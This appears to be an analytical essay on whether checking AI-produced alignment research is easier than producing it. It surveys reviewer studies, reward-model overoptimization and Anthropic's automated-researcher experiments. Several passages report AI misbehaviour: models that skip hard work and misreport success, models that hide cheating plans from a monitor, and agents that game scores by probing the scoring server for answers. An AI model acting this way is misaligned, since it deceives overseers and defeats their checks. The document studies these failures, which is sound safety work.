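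One commenter had the opposite experience, in which learning more about popular products mostly revealed good design decisions they would never have thought of. They added that a purchase only needs to be worthwhile to the buyer, not impossible to improve. This reasoning works well for shopping and most delegation, but it is less reassuring for safety research, where an unnoticed fault could be the one that matters most.

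Another comment gives an example closer to research, a paper claiming that a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of faked data or misused statistics, but can't reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is right. The comment places this problem outside NP, along with the problem of choosing the best fridge for one's own long-term values. A reply points out that nobody has stated the fridge problem precisely enough for it to belong to any complexity class, so the theory of P and NP has little bearing on it. Much the same is true of the question of whether the deception paper matters.

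In a later exchange under the same post, Wentworth denied claiming that most important properties are hard to check. Wentworth argued that nobody can safely outsource an AI system's alignment if even one property of the system is both necessary for people's survival and hard to verify. This is much easier to defend than the general claim that checking is hard. It also leaves evaluators plenty to do, because every property they can check is one less to worry about.

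Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) similarly separates alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both from the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual. Carlsmith is most optimistic about the first kind. On this view, Leike's second premise is true of part of alignment research, and the argument needs another reason to trust the rest.

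### Finding one flaw and showing there are none

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrates the general principle with bugs. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program. But if an AI model points to a possible bug, judging whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been.

Finding or confirming a bug is different from establishing that a program has none. One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but proving that there is no flaw means ruling one out everywhere it could be. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible inputs, so even a billion billion correct outputs would leave nearly all of the inputs untested.

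Showing that there are no flaws can still be easy. The wedding host can do it by checking a short, complete list of pairs. A formal proof can cover every input to a program at once, if somebody has specified exactly what the program should do. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that writing such a specification can take as much work as writing the code, and that its author may not understand what they want well enough to write it.

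The claim that a safety argument has no fatal gap is among the hardest to check. Nobody has a complete list of the ways such an argument could fail, which include a false assumption shared by everyone who reads it. Once a critic finds a gap, other people can often confirm it fairly quickly. But if no critic finds one, the argument may be sound, or the critics may not have known where to look.

Reviews that find nothing are much less reassuring if some flaws are invisible to every reviewer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a safety argument has a 50% chance of containing a fatal gap, and each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing any such gap. If ten reviewers find nothing, the chance of a gap falls to about 3%. But if no current reviewer would notice a third of fatal gaps, and the 30% chance applies only to the rest, the chance of a gap after ten clean reviews is still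 26%, and more clean reviews can't bring it below 25%.

Repeated rounds of criticism and revision have the same limit. Each round may improve the argument, but a round with no new criticism shows only that the critics have no more objections.

### Four versions of the claim

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean at least four things:

- Evaluating a piece of work takes less time than producing it.
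- Evaluators' verdicts are better than chance.
- Evaluators can usually pick the better of two pieces of work.
- Evaluators never accept bad work.

Evidence for one version of the claim that checking is easier than producing often does little to support another. A judge can decide quickly by tossing a coin, so speed alone doesn't show that the judgments are accurate. A judge who always picks the better of two safety arguments may be choosing between two bad ones. A judge can also avoid accepting bad work by rejecting everything.

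To see how far apart these versions are, suppose an AI system writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 50 are good. A reviewer spends an hour on each and accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. This reviewer is quick and far better than chance. Given one good proposal and one bad one, and tossing a coin when both get the same verdict, the reviewer would pick the good one 85% of the time. But the reviewer accepts 40 good proposals and 95 bad ones, so about 70% of the accepted proposals are bad. If 500 of the proposals had been good, only about 11% of the accepted ones would be bad. So how far people can trust accepted work depends on who or what produced it, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

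The last version is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least that they accept no bad ones. Leike discussed it in the comments under an earlier essay, *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*. If it were true, Leike wrote, training AI systems on human judgements should in principle be enough to align a system that does useful alignment research. Leike thought it was unlikely to be true, except possibly for the first systems that can do such work.

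In the same comment, Leike explains why rejecting good work matters less than accepting bad work. An evaluator who rejects nine out of ten good proposals can make up for it by having the AI system produce ten times as many. Extra proposals don't help an evaluator who accepts too many bad ones, because the number of bad proposals accepted grows in proportion.

Leike does expect a team with AI help to be better at evaluating alignment proposals than another team with AI help is at producing them. That could be true even if neither team is good enough. Whether AI help closes the gap is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test with language models.

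Other commenters used counting arguments to argue that judging by appearance could go badly wrong. One supposed that, of all possible texts of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would find a working proposal about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. More careful review would help, but perhaps not enough. The commenter guessed that five years' thought by a top researcher might reduce the promising proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, of which only one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion, would work.

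The numbers are made up, and a critic in the thread pointed out that the same argument would also count against proposals by people. Yet human researchers sometimes produce good work, because they are mostly trying to get the right answer rather than picking at random from everything that would impress a reviewer. The counting argument is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI research would be bad, but it does show that reviewers benefit a lot from the honesty and competence of the people whose work they read.

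### Would a correct solution convince anyone?

Leike also makes an argument that doesn't rely on examples from other fields. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not persuade anyone else to use the solution, because nobody else could tell whether it was any good. Every developer of advanced AI would have to solve the problem separately. This would be true even if people did all the research.

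A commenter in the same discussion expected the opposite problem, that convincing others would be too easy. The commenter wrote that people readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, and that the histories of philosophy and cryptography are full of examples. Turning an argument into mathematics is hard and doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to argue informally that the mathematical concepts match what people care about.

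Another participant answered that it is clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to invent one, and easier to recognise an attack than to devise one, even though people often make mistakes. The first commenter replied that cryptographers had spent far more effort learning what makes a system secure than designing AES, a widely used encryption standard. The commenter guessed that the design took perhaps a tenth as much effort, and said cryptographers still had no proof that AES was secure.

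This reply changes which work counts as part of evaluation. A cryptographer today can assess a new design fairly quickly, but only because others spent decades discovering kinds of attack. In a mature field, it seems fair to leave that earlier work out, since it is already done. Alignment researchers are still working out which failures to look for, so much of that work is still ahead of them.

Leike worries that sound arguments will fail to convince people, while the critic worries that flawed ones will succeed. How much an evaluator can learn from an argument's success depends on the ratio between the rates at which sound and flawed arguments convince people. Suppose 90% of sound arguments convince experts, but 60% of flawed ones do too. An evaluator who initially gave an argument even odds of being sound should then be only 60% confident in it after it convinces a panel of experts.

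So the argument from convincing others shows that people who distrust AI research on these grounds should also distrust human research, but it doesn't show that evaluation is accurate. However, as another commenter noted, a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but it is unlikely to have been chosen because it looks safe when it isn't. Readers who accept a colleague's argument rely partly on the colleague's good faith, and they may not be entitled to assume good faith from an AI system.

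### The deception paper under each version

A reviewer could read the invented deception paper in a few hours. Rerunning the training and the 500 conversations with the original code might take a few days, which is still much less time than it took to develop the method. Checking whether the figures are correct is therefore faster than doing the original work. The reviewer saves less time when judging what the drop in deception means, because the follow-up experiments could take as long as the original study.

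Reviewers would probably do better than chance at judging whether the work is competent, though that is a low bar. They could notice a missing comparison, or that 500 conversations are so similar that they provide little more evidence than 50 would. There is much less reason to expect reviewers to do better than chance at judging whether the paper will matter in ten years.

Picking the better of two papers works well when one is better in every respect. Suppose a second team tests the same method on car sellers, job applicants and diplomats, and repeats the training five times. A reviewer can confidently prefer the second paper without knowing how to define deception. But if both teams use the same AI model to mark the conversations, and it overlooks statements that are true but misleading, both papers may be wrong about how much deception is left.

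Whether reviewers could avoid accepting a bad paper depends on how much the paper claims. A careful reviewer could accept with very little risk that "in these 500 conversations, the share that this AI model marked as deceptive fell from 40% to 10%." But to safely accept that "this method reduces deception in language models," the reviewer would have to rule out every other explanation for the drop, including ones nobody has thought of.

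The paper would be safe to accept if it made only the narrow claim, but a developer who wants to know whether a new AI system will deceive its users needs something closer to the broad one. More papers would not necessarily provide it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even individually correct papers can lead to an overconfident conclusion if their uncertainties are linked and nobody accounts for this. For example, if ten accurate studies all relied on the same AI judge, a reviewer who checked them one at a time could approve every one without noticing that their uncertainties were linked.

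## How well does checking hold up when AI systems produce the work?

Most comparisons of producing and checking involve two people, an author and a reviewer. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can have the same model answer a question and then judge its own answer.

### Three gaps in one model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to answer questions (as a generator), estimate the chance that an answer contained a flaw (as a discriminator), and describe a flaw in words (as a critic).

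These jobs have different kinds of output, so Saunders and colleagues compared them by the quality of the answers each one leads to:

- **G:** the model writes one answer.
- **D:** the model writes two answers, and the discriminator picks the one less likely to have a flaw.
- **C:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

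Each gap is a difference in average quality. D minus G measures how well the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. C minus G measures how much people could improve the answers by relying on the model's critiques. D minus C is positive when the discriminator detects flaws that the critiques don't convey.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. It had no answer key, so paid labellers rated the summaries. The tasks with a key included adding two six-digit numbers, answering multiple-choice reading questions and solving 3-SAT puzzles, where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

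The discriminator and the critic both beat the generator, except where a model could not do the task at all. The discriminator did better than the critic on summaries and 3-SAT but worse on addition and the reading questions. Its lead on summaries stayed about the same in larger models. One possible reason is that the discriminator could recognise the style of labellers who often wrote poor summaries, which helps with guessing but gives a critic no specific flaw to point out.

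A positive gap between D and G shows only that the model picks the better of two answers more often than chance, because any picker that does so improves on a single answer. It doesn't show that the model judges well, or that judging took less skill than writing. The ratings of the summaries were also fallible, since labellers found about 50% more flaws when they saw the model's critiques than they had found alone.

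### Newer tests with an answer key

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that researchers use "generation-verification gap" to mean at least three things. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap is the difference between finding a solution and checking one, as in P versus NP. An aesthetic gap is the difference between writing great prose and recognising it. Judging whether research is important seems closest to the aesthetic kind, which is the hardest to measure.

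Davidson and colleagues measured how well models check facts. To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it, and when training moved on to other facts, they kept the ability to confirm it for longer. But when the researchers changed a fact, the models supplied the new answer yet confirmed both the old answer and the new one. This would be a problem in judging research, because new papers seldom list every earlier finding they replace.

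In theory, too, a model can get better at judging answers without getting correspondingly better at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had the same models mark the solutions without seeing the answer key. The researchers used the key only to score the marking.

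The most important result is that errors can be harder to catch when a stronger model makes them. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked right.

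A made-up example shows how this affects a filter. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model. If the weak model is right half the time, about 75% of its accepted solutions are right, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, about 82% of its accepted solutions are right, a gain of only two points. The strong model's accepted solutions are still more likely to be right, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from the model rather than the checking.

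A stronger verifier helped a good deal on problems of medium difficulty and very little on hard ones. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were checking, which is possible when a question has a single right answer. On hard problems, their own solution was often wrong, and 39.1% of their rejections of correct solutions involved such a mistake.

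Most of these models are now old, although Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns in some newer reasoning models. The problems used also all had definite answers, so checking probably works better on them than on open-ended research.

### Do better writers make better judges?

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) examined whether the models that produce the best answers are also the best judges. It ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their replies to those of a fixed rival, and again by how often they agreed with GPT-4o about which of two replies was better.

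Liu and colleagues found that ranking models by how well they judge answers gives very similar results to ranking them by how well they write answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose 805 requests are more open-ended. They used this result to build AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their judging alone.

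The result depends heavily on which comparisons are included. Liu and colleagues discarded those in which GPT-4o chose a different reply after the two replies swapped places, which made up 51% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58% of the AlpacaEval ones. When these comparisons were included, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. The correlations were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o as the standard.

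AlignEval used GPT-4o's preferences for both rankings because no answer key was available. A model that resembles GPT-4o would do well in each, whether or not its replies were good. More importantly, a correlation between the rankings doesn't measure the gap between how well models write and how well they judge. The two rankings could match perfectly even if every model wrote far better than it judged. AlignEval is therefore good evidence that judging tends to improve as models improve, but not that it improves fast enough to keep up with what they produce.

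### AI reviewers of research papers

None of these tasks is much like reviewing a scientific paper. The most detailed study of paper reviewing is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it came with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

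| Reviewer | Correct | Significance if correct (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. That is impressive, especially as newer models have since replaced all three. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. The limit may have helped the AI, since a reviewer with only five criticisms is likely to leave out minor points such as typos, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed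 all three tests, and GPT-5.2 made 259.

The scientists' ratings were also less reliable than they look. On a sample that two scientists rated separately, they agreed 86% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a different measure because kappa can be low when nearly every criticism gets the same verdict. Still, the figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. And because all 82 papers were later published, the study can't show how well AI reviewers recognise papers that don't deserve publication.

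Other studies compare overall verdicts instead of individual criticisms. Human reviewers often disagree on these verdicts, so the human standard is low. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between reviewers' scores, the same as the average Bornmann and colleagues found for journals.

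AI reviewers can predict conference decisions about as accurately as human reviewers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), an automated reviewer had an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.66 for humans. On papers from after the model's training data ended, both scored 0.66. But the choice of model seems to matter a great deal. On 50 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that one model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while another's had a correlation of about zero.

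Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15, about the same as two human reviewers' scores correlated with each other (0.14). AI reviewers agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.49.

This makes a panel of AI reviewers less useful than its members. Suppose each member's score correlates at *r* with the score of a human outside the panel, and the members' scores correlate at *s* with each other. The average of *k* members then correlates with the outsider's score at

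*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

One AI reviewer predicts a human's score about as well as another human does, but adding AI reviewers improves the prediction less than adding humans does. Four AI reviewers reach 0.19 and an unlimited number would reach 0.21, while four humans reach 0.23 and an unlimited number would reach 0.37. Adding AI reviewers helps less because they have more errors in common, judged by human standards, than human reviewers do.

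The written criticisms show the same pattern. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two humans. Together, the three AI reviewers made only 46% of the criticisms that humans made, though they commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of them. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and most of these were correct. It therefore seems sensible to add one AI reviewer to a human panel, but not to replace the panel with AI reviewers.

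Conferences have begun using AI reviews, although these questions remain unsettled. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) describes a pilot in which the AAAI conference produced an AI review for every one of its 22,977 main submissions. Baumann and colleagues report that people surveyed afterwards preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought them more likely to contain technical errors and to focus too much on minor points.

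### Work that looks more finished than it is

Most of the papers in these studies came from people trying to get things right. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research describes checking work produced by AI systems. It draws mainly on months of using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for long and difficult projects.

In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old code for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the model said it had not.

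Greenblatt often saw that models tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it was harder to tell whether they had done the work. They then reported success, with little or no mention of what they had skipped. On work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, they seemed to barely try. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to training that rewarded work for looking good to whatever graded it.

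When Greenblatt told a second copy of the model to be critical and to ignore the first copy's description of its work, the second copy usually gave a fair picture. But write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a project had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. Ratings could have a surprisingly weak relationship to real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

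These are one researcher's impressions, and Greenblatt warns that such projects are unusual and make the problem more visible. It was also often unclear whether a model was misleading or merely incompetent. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But Greenblatt thought something like it would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it, which is true of much of the research discussed here.

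### Choosing the best of many

AI systems also increase the amount of work to judge. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated systems can write a research paper for as little as $15, and that one system produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Such a system can be used to generate a large pool of papers or proposals and keep the one that scores best, but the winning score overstates how well this works.

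Suppose that scores and true quality are both normally distributed, that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The expected quality of an item with score *s* is then

*E*[quality | score = *s*] = ρ*s*.

With ρ = 0.5, an item's quality is on average only half as far above the mean as its score. That value is not too pessimistic, since the earlier estimates for a single reviewer were 0.41 and 0.58, depending on shared bias. The best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the quality of the item that earned it is on average about 1.25 standard deviations above.

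| Items in the pool | Top score | True quality of the top-scored item | True quality if 1 item in 100 fools the judge completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.00 |

Choosing from a larger pool still improves the winner's true quality in the third column, but the overestimate grows just as fast. This is a problem when the work must meet a fixed standard. For example, if a safety proposal has to be two standard deviations above average to be good enough, the winner out of 100 appears to pass comfortably but has only about a one in five chance of actually being good enough.

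The last column shows why heavy-tailed errors are worse. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. For this column, suppose that the judge is as good as before on 99% of items, but that the other 1% contain something, such as a fabricated result, that gives them an enormous score whatever their quality. A pool of 10 probably contains no such item. A pool of 100 contains at least one 63% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 almost always does. The judge then picks such an item, which is on average no better than one picked at random, so a larger pool eventually makes the choice worse.

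The argument reverses if true quality has a heavier tail than the judge's errors. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest and the judge's errors are modest, an extreme score probably belongs to one of those projects. This may describe the search for breakthroughs. It fits safety less well, because a safety argument can't be better than sound, while there is no obvious limit to how convincing an unsound one can be.

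### Training towards approval

Unlike picking from a fixed pool of work, training a system to earn higher scores changes the work itself, and so can change how well the scores measure quality.

As in the earlier model, treat each score as true quality plus an independent error. If quality has standard deviation σ_Q and the error has standard deviation σ_E, the correlation between score and quality is

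ρ = σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

If quality has a standard deviation σ_Q of 1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation σ_E of √3, the correlation ρ between score and quality is 0.5. Training can raise the score by improving the work or by making the judge err in the work's favour, for example through more confident wording. Once the easy improvements run out, exploiting the judge may be easier than improving the work. If some outputs exploit the judge much more than others, the error varies more. Doubling σ_E while quality varies as much as before lowers ρ to 0.28. If the outputs that exploit the judge also do less real work, as in the cheating runs that Greenblatt describes, ρ can fall to zero or below.

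Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment on optimising against an imperfect judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A *reward model* learns to score answers as people would. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

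They measured how far optimisation had moved the answers by *d*, the square root of a standard measure of the distance between two distributions (the KL divergence). When they simply picked the best-scored of many answers, the true reward roughly followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks at *d* = α/2β and then declines, so even picking did harm if they pushed it far enough. When they trained the language model instead, the formula was *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The experiment had a clear standard of truth only because one model's opinion counted as correct by definition.

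Work since 2025 has found similar effects with judges that read text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second model detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. A little of this pressure helped, but with more, the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

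Baumann and colleagues tested whether a language model could raise research papers' AI review scores by rewriting them without new experiments. They gave the model 60 ICLR papers, each with its AI review, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and rewrites by GPT models also raised the scores that Claude gave. Most changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". The more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the results did not support. The rewrites added no evidence, though clearer writing may justify a slightly higher score. The test was also mild, since each paper was rewritten only once, with no training and no search for the highest-scoring version.

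Longer loops are already in use. Kong and colleagues describe an automated system called ARIS that revised a draft overnight in response to reviews, raising its score from 5.0 to 7.5. The system also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the draft probably did improve, but we can't tell from the score by how much because the system was working to raise it.

The same doubt would apply to the invented deception paper if its researchers had trained the car seller on scores from the AI model that later measured its deception. The fall from 40% to 10% could then mean that the seller had become more honest, or that it had learned which misleading statements that model fails to detect. Measuring deception with a second model that played no part in the training would help to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In Greenblatt's experience, though, when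 a system used regular reviews to steer its own project, separate reviewers with somewhat different instructions also seemed to become worse at judging the result.

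## What can experiments with known answers show about research without them?

Researchers need to know the right answer to measure how far a judge's mistakes distort a result, so they can experiment on questions they can already answer. A weak judge supervises the work while the researchers keep the correct answers hidden, then use them to score the result. They hope a method that does well in these experiments would also do well on problems whose answers nobody knows. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two studies that used hidden answers or hidden tests to find out whether AI systems can do alignment research.

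### A weak teacher and a strong student

The best-known version of this design comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small language model stood in for the person and a large one for the more capable system. The procedure, which later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) have adopted, has three steps:

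1. Train the small model on correct answers. Its accuracy on a test is the *weak performance*.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak performance and the ceiling that a method closes:

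PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model is right 75% of the time after learning from the small one. The large model has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

A student model can beat the teacher it learned from because it has already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the teacher's labels mainly have to show it which question to answer. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to rely on its own confident predictions. Students recovered much less when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

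PGR measures how much of the gap between weak and ceiling performance a student recovers, not how accurate the student is. If weak performance is 60% and the ceiling is 65%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 1 but is still wrong 35% of the time. A small gap also makes PGR noisier. Here, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.2, compared with 0.05 when the gap is 20 points.

Nobody can calculate PGR without an answer key, because all three terms in its formula depend on one. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the correct answers many times while developing them, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They acknowledge that researchers won't have such answers for tasks that people can't evaluate.

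### Nine AI agents and two people

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to AI agents. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to raise the PGR. Each had its own workspace, along with access to a shared forum for results and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The workspaces did not contain the correct answers.

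Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

This result doesn't show that the agents had better ideas per hour. Two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in 140 hours, less than a fifth of the agents' 800. The human researchers were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But the result still matters in practice, because a developer can buy 800 hours of an agent's time far more easily than 800 hours of a specialist's.

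The people running the experiment also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as looking inside the student model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

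### Trying the methods elsewhere

The agents could submit predictions any number of times, so they were in effect fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the best methods on new data, where the student had to classify a maths answer or a piece of code as correct or incorrect. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Its code score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

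Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. So the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have performed.

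The method that failed estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and combines this with the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time, but the student gives A only a 20% chance of being the better reply. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the answer is 70%, and the method simply repeats the teacher's label. Something close to this seems to have happened in the production trial, where the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had asked for those preferences too crudely, by making the model choose A or B without any reasoning.

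### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped solutions by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often right. Some agents trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

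The cleverest trick was to extract answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for one test question, kept the rest the same and checked whether the score went up. Each question had only two possible answers, so the change in score revealed the right one. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, but repeating it for every question would have revealed the entire answer key. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when agents were allowed about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

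None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The main results come from the chat data, partly because those data were harder to game than the maths and code data.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), was much larger. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, hallucination and *sycophancy*, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them on a small open model for about half an hour at a time and receive scores.

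Here the researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or about 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. The agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which made it much harder to extract the answers one at a time.

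Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all the tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations and another scores how badly the model under test behaves.

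The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on the failure in question. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a training method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

In the deception example from Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. These figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison for these reasons.

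A separate test is more informative about human guidance. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. When every idea gets a score within an hour or so, a good first guess may not matter much. Anthropic similarly concluded from the April study that the number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That seems plausible when a computer can discard the bad ideas, but in research without a score, judges have to do that, so more ideas mean more work for them.

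The last experiment was closer to what a developer might want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

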